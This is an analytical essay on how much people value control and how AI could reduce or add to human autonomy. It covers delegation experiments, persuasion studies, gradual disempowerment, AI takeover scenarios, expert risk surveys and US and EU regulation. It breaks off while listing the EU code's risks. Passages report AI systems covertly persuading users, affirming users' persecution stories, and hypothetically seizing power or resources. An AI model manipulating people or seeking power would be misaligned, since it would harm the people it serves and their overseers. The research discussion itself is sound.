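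The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. In his scenario, as retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger tells you that your life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, nearly all of them should accept this offer. In De Brigard's original study, only about half of the students accepted when they knew nothing about their life outside the program. Telling them that they were really rich artists in Monaco made little difference. De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that attachment to the status quo and fear of risk may explain much of people's usual refusal to enter Nozick's machine.

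Critics reply that unplugging would mean losing everyone they know, so people may stay out of loyalty to friends rather than attachment to the familiar. Experiments that vary this loss find that it matters, but the status quo still seems to have some influence. When researchers asked people to choose for a stranger, in a version designed to weaken the pull of the status quo, the share who favoured the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version.

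Some philosophers object that untrained people misunderstand such strange cases and that expert judgements are better evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* covers this debate. Expert judgements may help a list theorist, who wants to know what is really good for people, but they don't help a desire theorist, who needs to know what ordinary people want.

About half of the students would have left a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about, which suggests they placed at least some value on reality. But these studies show that the share of people who refuse is a poor measure of how much people value it.

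The same doubt applies to the choice between the self-governed and arranged futures. People reading that comparison already more or less choose their own jobs and partners. Suppose they learned an AI system had quietly arranged their careers and marriages all along, and could stop tomorrow. Some would be furious and ask it to stop. Others would probably ask it to continue, but an evaluator who asked only whether people would give up the control they already have would not discover this preference.

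### Handing decisions to AI systems

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too rarely to both, even when they knew that the agent performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to keep control of the decision.

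That is plausible, but someone who knows that an agent performs better than people in general may still think that they would do better themselves. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, describes managers who kept hiring decisions away from a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own skill. They delegated more once they had seen their own mistakes. Learning that they are bad at a task shouldn't reduce the value people place on control itself, so part of the managers' reluctance came from a mistaken belief about their skill.

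The evidence is mixed on whether people become less reluctant to hand decisions to an AI system once they have seen it perform well. According to Irlenbusch, feedback on performance makes people rely on AI more but rarely removes their wish for personal control. In other experiments he reviews, people decided whether to delegate mainly by what they expected to earn. The Swiss economics institute TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them, as long as it picked the one with the highest expected payment.

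Clearly fewer people in that experiment delegated to an algorithm that tried to follow their preferences, as inferred from their earlier choices, than to one that ignored their tastes. This is some evidence against the view that people will accept an arranged life if the AI system follows their preferences. In Sen's terms, the algorithm that followed their preferences offers more effective power, because it aims at what the person would have chosen. Perhaps people found the other algorithm easier to understand, or doubted that this one could judge their preferences correctly. Lotteries are also a special case, since most people have no personal stake in how to pick one.

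People who hesitate to hand over a task often still want help with it, as long as they make the final decision. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser, which made suggestions, and only 19% preferred an AI delegate, which negotiated for them, even though the delegate brought the largest gains. Those who chose the adviser mostly said that they wanted to stay in control. But participants weren't told how good the AI was, so some of them may have turned down the extra money without knowing it was there, in which case their choice doesn't show that they valued control more than the money.

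People seem much less resistant to a system they can overrule. In a pricing experiment, between 45% and 86% of participants used an algorithm, depending on the setting, and more of them used it when they could override it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with some experience of AI about nine tasks, each from a different area of life. Similarly, many were content for an AI agent to do most of the work if a person stayed involved or had final authority.

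If people want the last word, they may lose little by having it. A traveller who approves a flight with one tap keeps almost all the benefit of having an AI agent find it. The loss becomes large when the person with the last word understands much less than the system does. She can then either approve everything, in which case her authority is nominal, or overrule the system when it is right.

How much people want to decide for themselves also depends on the decision. Wheeler and colleagues found that people were more willing to automate communication and travel than health care and professional work. People were less willing to automate an activity if they worried that automation would make it less fulfilling, and more willing if they expected to save money. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic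 decisions. Participants traded control against better outcomes in both, but how they weighted the two depended on the context.

For some decisions, people want less control. Irlenbusch describes two experiments with real donations to charity in which participants handed moral choices to an AI more readily than to another person, apparently because this let them shed responsibility. Someone who has to decide which of two relatives gets a place in a care home might be relieved to have an AI system choose. An assessment that gave autonomy the same weight in every decision would count that person's loss of control as a harm, even if they welcomed it.

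*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between countries and is based on answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. The table shows the share who said they would accept an AI system in each of four roles.

| Role | Average across countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 76% | 51% | 89% |
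| Adviser on a minor mental health problem | 61% | 33% | 86% |
| Teacher for one's child | 50% | 25% | 77% |
| Doctor making a diagnosis | 45% | 26% | 71% |

Egypt was among the most willing countries and France among the least. Women were less willing than men in every role, and the difference was largest for the doctor, at about 14 percentage points. Yankouskaya and colleagues still found a gap of nearly 30 points between the most and least willing countries after adjusting for gender, trust in online information, optimism and several other traits.

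These figures don't show how much people in different countries value autonomy, because a patient who refuses an AI doctor usually sees a human one and has no more control over the diagnosis. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports a survey with the same problem. It asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks, and strong majorities in every country preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. Respondents were choosing who should decide for them, not whether to decide for themselves. In the 35 countries, trust in online information was also the strongest predictor of people's answers, which suggests that many were judging how well an AI system would do the job. They answered in 2023, when AI systems were far worse at it.

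### From quiz questions to civilisations

Every prize in the quiz experiment was $20, so the results don't show whether the premium for control grows with the stakes or is a fixed sum. An evaluator who applied the premium of 8% to 15% to the 40 years that the average person has left would conclude that people would give up between three and six years of life to keep control. But the premium could equally be a fixed sum of about a dollar, which is negligible next to a longer life.

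The premium seems to have a limit. When participants thought one bet was more than 20 percentage points likelier to pay off than the other, they almost always took it, regardless of who had to answer the question. An advanced AI system might outperform its users by a much wider margin. If people treat medical or investment decisions as they treated the quiz, they will hand most of them to the AI once they believe it is that much better.

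The experiments may also understate what people would pay for control. Participants risked losing control of only one small payment and still decided nearly everything else in their lives. Giving up a decision may matter much more to someone who has few left. If so, the premium people pay to keep one more decision is a poor guide to how much they value having any at all. Researchers can't test this with a paid experiment, but studies of people who have lost most of their control, such as prisoners or residents of strict care homes, would be more informative than quizzes.

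Evidence about individual choices is even harder to apply to collective self-government. If people mainly want their own efforts to determine their own results, elections should have little appeal, since one vote almost never decides the outcome. When economists gave decision rights to teams, those that agreed easily valued the rights much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on them. Teams that quarrelled valued them very highly. A large electorate is more like a quarrelling team than a harmonious one, but it is hard to draw a conclusion from this, because members of a divided team may value the rights as a way to defeat the other side, which isn't what people usually mean by self-government.

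Surveys address the political question more directly, though respondents have no money at stake in their answers. A survey of 17,000 people in 16 developed countries, reported by Magistro, found opinion divided on governments' use of algorithms, with 55.6% supporting most of the reasons the researchers offered for it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

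A person can think that an AI system would decide better than her senator and still not want it to replace him, because she can vote the senator out. Voters already delegate most public decisions, but they keep the power to dismiss the people who make them. In these surveys, respondents weren't asked how much money or how many years of life they would give up to keep that power.

Finally, all these answers come from people who grew up making most decisions without AI. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. They may have learned that it works well, lost interest in doing the task themselves, or been more willing from the start. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* lists the default setting among the most important factors when consumers choose between an algorithm and a person,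 along with price, accuracy, stakes and speed. If an AI system decides unless someone objects, more people will let it decide, and their children may never think of the matter as a decision.

People might also want control more as it became scarce, just as some people took up baking bread once they no longer had to. But suppose they wanted it less, and the average premium they placed on it fell from 12% to 2% over twenty years of living with AI systems. An evaluator who relied on the latest figure would conclude that losing control didn't matter much, even though the systems she was evaluating might have caused the drop.

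## What advanced AI does to human autonomy, and how the effect is measured

Evidence about how much people want control can help an evaluator decide how much weight to give autonomy. She also needs to know how much autonomy an AI system would remove or add, which few researchers have measured directly. Most have measured something close to it, such as how easily a chatbot changes people's minds or how worried experts are. Some of these figures would be badly misleading if used as values of $A$, the autonomy term in a social value function.

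### Changing people's minds

Manipulating someone means changing what they believe or want in a way that bypasses their reasoning. An AI companion might learn that a widower is loneliest late at night and wait until then to suggest a more expensive subscription. He can refuse, and everything it tells him may be true, but the system partly created the desire he acts on.

AI systems can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because people gave actual money, the effect can't come only from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. But the donations don't show that anybody lost autonomy. If a chatbot accurately tells a woman what bed nets cost and she gives $20 to a malaria charity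 as a result, she has acted for her own reasons, and perhaps for better ones than before. She might have given the same $20 if the chatbot had made up a story about a dying child, so the amount she gave doesn't show whether she was informed or deceived.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

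This is reassuring about slow, hidden persuasion, at least on one policy over two months. It also shows why a change of opinion is a poor measure of lost autonomy. An evaluator who equated the two would rate the open conversation 21 times as harmful as the hidden persuasion, even though hidden persuasion is the greater affront because people can't guard against it. Persuasive power may reduce autonomy, but to turn it into a figure for $A$, researchers would have to find out whether people still endorse their new opinions once they learn how the chatbot produced them.

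### Relying on an assistant

A bookkeeper who lets an AI system do her accounts for five years may lose the ability to spot its mistakes or to work without it. Although she agreed to every step, she would then have fewer real options, and the company that sets the price would have more power over her. Relying on something doesn't always reduce autonomy, though. Most people rely on farmers for food and still run their own lives. The effect on the bookkeeper's autonomy depends on whether she could switch to another supplier, have someone check the work, or relearn the skill in a reasonable time.

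In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and other Anthropic researchers used a method that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. They looked for signs of lost autonomy in exchanges that could lead users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that were not authentically their own, or to actions that went against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some cases, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or gave a firm moral verdict on someone who wasn't there. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users apparently sent word for word.

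One in a thousand conversations is less rare than it sounds, because someone who has three conversations a day would average about one case a year. But the cases probably cluster among a small number of users, so most people would have fewer and a few would have many more.

Of the measures discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring personal autonomy, because it concerns whether people's beliefs and values remain their own. But it detects only the potential for harm. A man who asks for a message ending his engagement may have made up his mind months ago, and the transcript won't show whether he later felt that the decision was his. Researchers could use follow-up interviews to estimate how often a flagged conversation reduced someone's autonomy. Without that estimate, the rate is of little use for $A$.

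Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its assistant on those ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, much as the system in the Bob example learned to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Satisfaction with an assistant may rise as autonomy falls, so evaluators can't use satisfaction as a measure of autonomy.

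*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants rather than their users. Language models write simulated requests and grade the assistant's replies on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. The assistants showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so whether they best suit a user who cares about autonomy depends on the weight given to manipulation.

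The benchmark measures how a model behaves toward imaginary users. It could help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but a higher score doesn't establish that any user became more autonomous. The six habits also suit some people better than others. A student may benefit from an assistant that makes her work through the problem, while a nurse at the end of a night shift may just want the answer.

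### Decisions that people can't challenge

AI systems also make or shape decisions about people who never chose to use them. A benefits office might stop a man's housing support because a program scored his claim as suspicious. If his caseworker doesn't know how the program reached the score and can't overrule it, the man can't get a mistake corrected or find out what to do differently. Even if the program is usually right, the office has power over him that he can't challenge.

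Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that oversight fails here because opacity, the number of decisions, and barriers to access combine. The number of decisions alone can overwhelm a well-designed appeals system. If a program decides two million claims a year and gets 3% of them wrong, 60,000 people have grounds to appeal. A tribunal that can hear 10,000 cases a year will leave most of them without a remedy, however fair its hearings are.

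Governments could measure non-domination fairly well with records they already keep. Reasonable indicators include the share of people who can get a human to reconsider a decision, how long that takes, and how often the decision changes. These indicators could form part of $A$, though they would not measure whether people's desires are their own.

### When institutions stop needing people

A society could also lose control of its future without anybody manipulating voters or ignoring their appeals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human labour, thought and consent. If AI systems can supply what people used to, that need weakens, and so does people's influence.

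1. A company replaces workers with AI systems because they are cheaper or better. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business, and governments that refuse to automate fall behind their rivals.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. The state gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and it needs fewer people as officials and soldiers.
3. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey lose most of their force. Companies and governments pay more attention to whoever controls the AI systems they now depend on, and those owners use their influence to obtain favourable laws.
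4. People still vote, but they no longer have the expertise, money or bargaining power to reverse what has happened.

Workers can lose bargaining power to AI even if they keep the right to strike. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 depend on workers. A general strike would reduce output by 60 units, so the government has to listen. If AI systems take over most jobs until only 5 units depend on workers, the same strike would reduce output by only 5, and the government would have much less reason to listen.

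Changes in one area speed up changes in the others. If AI systems write most of the news and entertainment, people may hear few arguments for taking control back. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has little reason to encourage such arguments.

In the fourth step, a setback becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to restore it. This can happen even if people survive and prosper. They point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment. A city that lets an AI system run its buses can still take the job back if it keeps the right to cancel, an alternative operator, and a council able to make the change. The right to cancel is much less useful if the council has dismissed everyone who understands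 bus timetables.

One objection is that many countries treat pensioners and severely disabled people reasonably well, although their economies need little labour from them. Law, the vote and ordinary sympathy evidently protect people who have no economic leverage. The objection is important, but those groups live among workers who love them, vote with them and expect to grow old. After general automation, there might be no large group with leverage to protect the rest. No society has been in that position, so the past gives limited guidance either way.

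Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think institutions could lose touch with people well before AI replaces most workers. In one of their examples, a government agency invites public comments and checks every writer's identity. Officials have traditionally treated a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared enough to put in the effort. Once AI assistants write most of the letters, officials can no longer infer this from a polished argument, and the agency may misjudge what the public wants even though every letter comes from a real citizen.

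### How powerful the AI systems would have to be

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines a more sudden route, in which AI systems actively seize power. He thinks whether people would lose power as a result depends on the kind of power the systems gain. If AI systems gain illegitimate power over people, then people are disempowered by definition. But if the systems gain power to do things, people need not lose any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and her patients also become able to do more. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology are useful for almost any goal. That argument concerns power to do things, so a further argument is needed to show that people would lose power.

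Bales considers whether AI systems might want to control people, either for their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires abilities within a certain range, because a weak system couldn't control people, while an extremely powerful one might have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Even within that range, force has to benefit the systems more than trade would. Nations often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to conquer them, and people who still had AI systems on their side could fight back.

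The other explanation is that AI systems might take the land, energy and materials that people need. They could do this even if people were useless and harmless to them, but only if their goals required a lot of resources. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, might have reason to seize the world's power stations, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute has little reason to do so.

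Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. His argument is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which he mentions but sets aside. That would require systems good enough to replace most workers and officials, but the systems wouldn't need unlimited ambitions or even to seek power. The capability required is still high, but much lower than for radical disempowerment, and AI companies are openly trying to reach it.

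One of Bales's scenarios also shows how hard it is to quantify collective self-government. In it, people keep the Earth and govern it well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales counts humanity as largely disenfranchised, because it has no say in most of what happens. $A$ falls almost to zero if it is defined as humanity's share of all important decisions, but stays the same if it is defined as people's control over their own affairs.

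### How AI could increase autonomy

Poor health takes away control as well as comfort. A man on dialysis may spend twelve hours a week in treatment and have to plan his work and travel around it. If AI-designed medicine gave him working kidneys, he could take a job abroad or go away for two weeks. Only this added control belongs under $A$, since $W$ already covers the relief from illness.

Longer lives would give people time to change direction. Someone who expected to live to 300 could train as a vet at 60. But adding up autonomy over a lifetime can give strange results. Suppose a person today has 40 years left and makes 80% of the important decisions in her life, while a person in an AI-run future has 1,400 years and makes 30%. Multiplying the years by the shares gives 32 and 420. The second person scores about thirteen times higher, even though she controls less than half as much of her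 life at any given time. An evaluator who finds this perverse should compare how autonomous people are in each year instead.

AI could also free people from work they do only because they need the money. With a secure income, a cleaner could refuse a night shift, leave a manager who bullies her, or look after her father for a year. But if a ministry or an AI company could stop her payments at will, she would depend on it and, unlike with an employer, couldn't leave. A legal right to the income, or a share in the ownership of the AI systems, would protect her better.

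Automation that frees her from work also takes away her power to strike. It could therefore increase personal autonomy while weakening collective self-government.

Expert advice is a more immediate gain in autonomy. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might ignore an eviction notice because she doesn't understand it. An AI system can tell her that she has fourteen days to reply, explain her options and draft a letter, so that she can decide whether to fight. She gains much less if the company that owns the system earns commission from landlords, because the system may then leave out her best option.

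Some of the largest gains in autonomy would go to disabled people. A blind man who once had to ask a neighbour to read out his bank statements can have his phone read them and keep his finances private. A woman who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease can use a synthetic voice to argue with her doctors herself. Both might use AI all day and be unable to manage without it, so a measure that counted heavy reliance as lost autonomy would wrongly show that they had become less autonomous.

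The studies described so far are not designed to detect gains like these. The Anthropic researchers looked for disempowerment, and the persuasion experiments tested whether AI could change people's minds. An evaluator who used only such studies would conclude that AI either reduces autonomy or has no effect on it.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is the broadest attempt to rate the danger. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

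One of the risks was "Loss of human agency and autonomy", in which 127 experts claimed expertise. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It also lists possible results, such as feeling disempowered, being unable to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The definition therefore combines a cause of lost autonomy, the loss itself and some of its effects on welfare.

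For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. Without new safeguards, loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which had a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5. With the measures, experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but gave only five risks more than 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its estimated chance was between 5% and 10%.

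Those percentages depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined the levels for ten areas of harm, from deaths to privacy. The table shows the top three levels in three of these areas. The fourth column converts the financial losses into lives at the US agencies' rate of $10 million per life.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss converted into lives | Democratic norms |
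|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 10 | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 10 to 1,000 | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | 10,000 to over 1 million | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

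The scale puts the permanent end of democracy everywhere on the same level as a $100 billion loss. Its thresholds for money and deaths are also inconsistent. At the official rate of $10 million per life, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, but the scale requires 1 million deaths to reach the same level.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, which would make it 10,000 times as bad as the smallest catastrophic financial loss. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and say a proper answer would need a separate study. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They tested the scale on six people and adjusted it, but kept a single scale because they had to compare 24 very different risks.

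Experts can also have the same mean score while expecting very different amounts of harm. An expert who gives 50 points to the lowest level and 50 to the highest has a mean of 3, as does one who is certain that the harm will be substantial. If both are thinking of deaths, the first expects at least 500,000 and the second fewer than 100.

Some experts' comments show what they had in mind when they rated the loss of agency. One cited financial losses of over $10,000 that had already occurred, and gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards because of gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Another expected more suicides as people came to depend on AI for emotional support. Suicides and financial losses are losses of welfare, so an evaluator who used these ratings for $A$ would count many harms twice.

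The ratings therefore summarize how much harm the experts fear across several values combined. They could help a government decide which risks to study first, but they don't measure anybody's autonomy. The probabilities also need to be read with caution. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

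*Unmitigated?*, a companion study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies. Only 4% of the companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, compared with 41% for discrimination. These percentages measure what companies disclose, and a company might protect its users' autonomy well without mentioning it. The sample left out unlisted developers such as OpenAI.

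### Measuring autonomy itself

Researchers could estimate $A$ by asking people every few months who made the important decisions in their lives, whether they could have chosen differently, and whether they would choose the same again if they knew how an AI system had influenced them. They could give an AI assistant to a random subset of participants to separate its effects from differences between people who use AI and those who don't.

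They would still have to look beyond the average. Suppose an assistant raises autonomy by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ten disabled residents of a village and lowers it by 0.05 for the other 90. The gains add up to 3 and the losses to 4.5, so average autonomy falls by only 0.015, even though the assistant has changed everyone's autonomy and helped those who probably had the least to begin with.

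Self-government is harder to study because researchers cannot assign it at random. Governments could track some warning signs that would reveal growing dependence on AI before people lost control, such as how much of their revenue comes from wages and whether each ministry could operate for a week without AI. A more direct indicator would be how often policy follows a clear public majority when the owners of AI systems want something else. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that organised and wealthy groups already get their way more often than others. Researchers would therefore need to record a baseline before AI changes this much further.

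## How regulators and AI developers treat these values now

Anyone deciding whether to allow an AI system has no reliable figure for how much autonomy it adds or removes. US regulators have long had the same problem with dignity and fairness, which also have no market price.

### Dignity in US cost-benefit analysis

Under Executive Order 12866 (1993), a federal agency may issue a regulation only if it concludes that the benefits justify the costs. Agencies must include costs and benefits that are hard to quantify, and this requirement remains in the order as amended in 2025 (*EO12866 amended by EO14215*). President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) also lets agencies discuss in words any values they can't put into numbers, "including equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts".

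This order allows but doesn't require agencies to consider dignity, and it gives no guidance on how much dignity should count. It also leaves open why dignity matters, so an official could cite it on the welfarist ground that humiliation makes people miserable or on the Kantian ground that humiliating people is wrong in itself.

President Trump changed much of the surrounding guidance in 2025 but left both orders in force. He revoked a 2023 order that, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, had begun an update of Circular A-4, the government's manual for cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), then replaced the updated manual with the 2003 version.

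| Order or guidance | Bearing on values without a price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order 12866 (1993) | Agencies must consider benefits that are hard to quantify | In force, amended in 2025 |
| Order 13563 (2011) | Agencies may discuss dignity and fairness in words | In force; the Justice Department applied it in April 2026 |
| Circular A-4 (2003) | Recommends break-even analysis | Reinstated in 2025 |
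| Circular A-4 (2023) | Replaced the 2003 version | Revoked in 2025 |
| Order 14192 (2025) | Limits agencies' total regulatory costs, whatever the benefits | In force |

The last order requires an agency that issues a new regulation to identify ten old ones to repeal and to save at least as much as the new one costs. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) told agencies that Order 12866 still applies and that benefits must still justify costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the ten-for-one rule in effect replaces that test with a comparison of costs and savings.

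Suppose an agency wants to guarantee that a person reviews any decision by an AI system to stop someone's disability payments, at a cost of $50 million a year. Under Order 12866, the agency can argue that the dignity of claimants justifies the cost. Under Order 14192, it now usually has to find $50 million of savings elsewhere as well, and the benefit to claimants' dignity doesn't reduce that amount. The order exempts regulations on matters such as national security and immigration, but it has no exemption for rules that protect dignity.

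### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't price a benefit can ask how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. If $C$ is the annual cost, $B$ the annual value of the benefits that have a price, and $N$ the number of times a year that people enjoy the unpriced benefit, the break-even value is

$$v^* = \frac{C-B}{N}$$

The rule is worthwhile if each instance of the unpriced benefit is worth more than $v^*$. Officials only need to know whether its value is above or below this figure.

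The Department of Justice used the method in 2010 for a rule requiring more space around toilets in single-user toilet rooms. Many wheelchair users move onto a toilet from the side, and the old standard often didn't leave room for this, so they had to bring a helper, risk needing one, or stay away. The department put a money value on the time the extra space would save, but not on safety, independence, or avoiding stigma and humiliation.

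| | Outward-opening doors | Inward-opening doors |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per use | About 5½ minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Costs minus priced benefits, over the life of the rule | $454 million | $266.3 million |
| The same, per year | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses per year | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per use | Just under 5 cents | About $2.20 |

The rooms with inward-opening doors cost much more per use because the door takes up space and fewer people benefit. The department thought disabled people would value independence and the other benefits at far more than 5 cents, and at about $2.20 or more. It based this on its "experience and informed judgment", not a survey.

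At 5 cents, the method nearly settles the question, because hardly anyone would say that using a toilet without help is worth less than that. At $2.20 it leaves more to judgement, and at $20 the answer might change. The result also doesn't establish that dignity matters for its own sake. The unpriced benefits include safety and avoiding the distress of humiliation, so a strict welfarist could easily value these at 5 cents or more and support the rule without giving dignity any separate weight.

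The result also depends on the number of uses, and the department's figures are inconsistent. It valued the time saved at just under $10 an hour, or about 90 cents per use of a room with an outward-opening door. At 677 million uses a year, the annual benefit would be about $600 million. But the department put the benefits at about $900 million over the life of the rule. That is about $65 million a year when converted in the same way as the net cost, which corresponds to only 70 million uses a year. The department also called the $900 million "net benefits", which can't be right if costs exceed priced benefits by $454 million.

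If the smaller number of uses is correct, the break-even value for outward-opening doors rises from 5 cents to about 45 cents a visit. The same correction for inward-opening doors, assuming the same hourly value of time, raises it from $2.20 to more than $30. Timing may explain some of the gap, since builders would add the new rooms gradually and benefits in later years count for less. In that case, the department should have discounted the later uses before dividing by them. The rule for outward-opening doors still looks easy to defend at 45 cents a visit, but at $30 the rule for inward-opening doors needs an argument about what independence is worth.

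Break-even analysis is also less useful for deciding how strict a rule should be. Posner and Sunstein discuss a rule that makes companies disclose whether they use minerals that finance mass atrocities. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the rule would cost industry about $5 billion and thought this reasonable because Congress had asked for one. Posner and Sunstein ask what the commission should have done if a slightly more effective version had cost $50 billion. Showing that the cheaper rule is better than no rule doesn't answer that. The commission would also have to compare the extra $45 billion with the extra disclosure, and the break-even value for that comparison would be much higher.

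Agencies don't always do even the first calculation. In April 2026 the Justice Department gave state and local governments another year to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people. It estimated that the delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years (Federal Register, 2026). It acknowledged that some people would have to ask for accessible documents and wait for them, but it couldn't quantify the benefits they would lose. It noted, without mentioning dignity, that both executive orders let agencies discuss values that can't be quantified.

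The department could have calculated a break-even point from its own earlier analysis, which put the benefits of accessible websites, with the later deadlines, at an average of about $4.5 billion a year. By that estimate, the delay does more harm than good if disabled people lose more than about three-fifths of an average year's benefits. The department argued that many governments would have missed the original deadline anyway, so users would lose less than a full year. That is a fair point, but those governments wouldn't have paid for compliance either, so the delay would also save less money.

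The same method could help with some AI systems. If a city would save $40 million a year by letting an AI system decide two million benefit claims, the break-even value is $20 per claim. Officials could then ask whether it is worth $20 to a claimant to explain her case to a person. The method is harder to apply to collective self-government because it is unclear what to divide the savings by. An official could divide by the number of citizens, elections or years, and would get a different break-even value each time.

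### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, protects the charter's rights alongside health and safety. The act's preamble describes the aim as AI that serves people and respects their dignity and personal autonomy.

The Act bans some uses of AI. For example, employers may not use it to infer workers' emotions, however much this would raise productivity, except for medical or safety reasons. The law treats this as wrong in general, so a worker doesn't have to prove that it harmed her.

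The ban on manipulation is weaker. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ruth's assistant, which wore down her wish to decide for herself and left her happier, might therefore be legal. A regulator could argue that losing her independence is itself a significant harm, but that would mean siding with list theorists against hedonists.

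The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must reduce these risks to a level they judge acceptable, a term the Act doesn't define. They must also design the systems so that a person can oversee them and override or stop them. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

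Human oversight and explanations address non-domination fairly directly, because they give people some control over a system that has power over them. They may not achieve much if the overseer has only thirty seconds per case, as the earlier example of an overwhelmed appeals tribunal suggests.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under the EU AI Act. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

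Its safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks in every case:

- **Weapons.** The model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** It could help people carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
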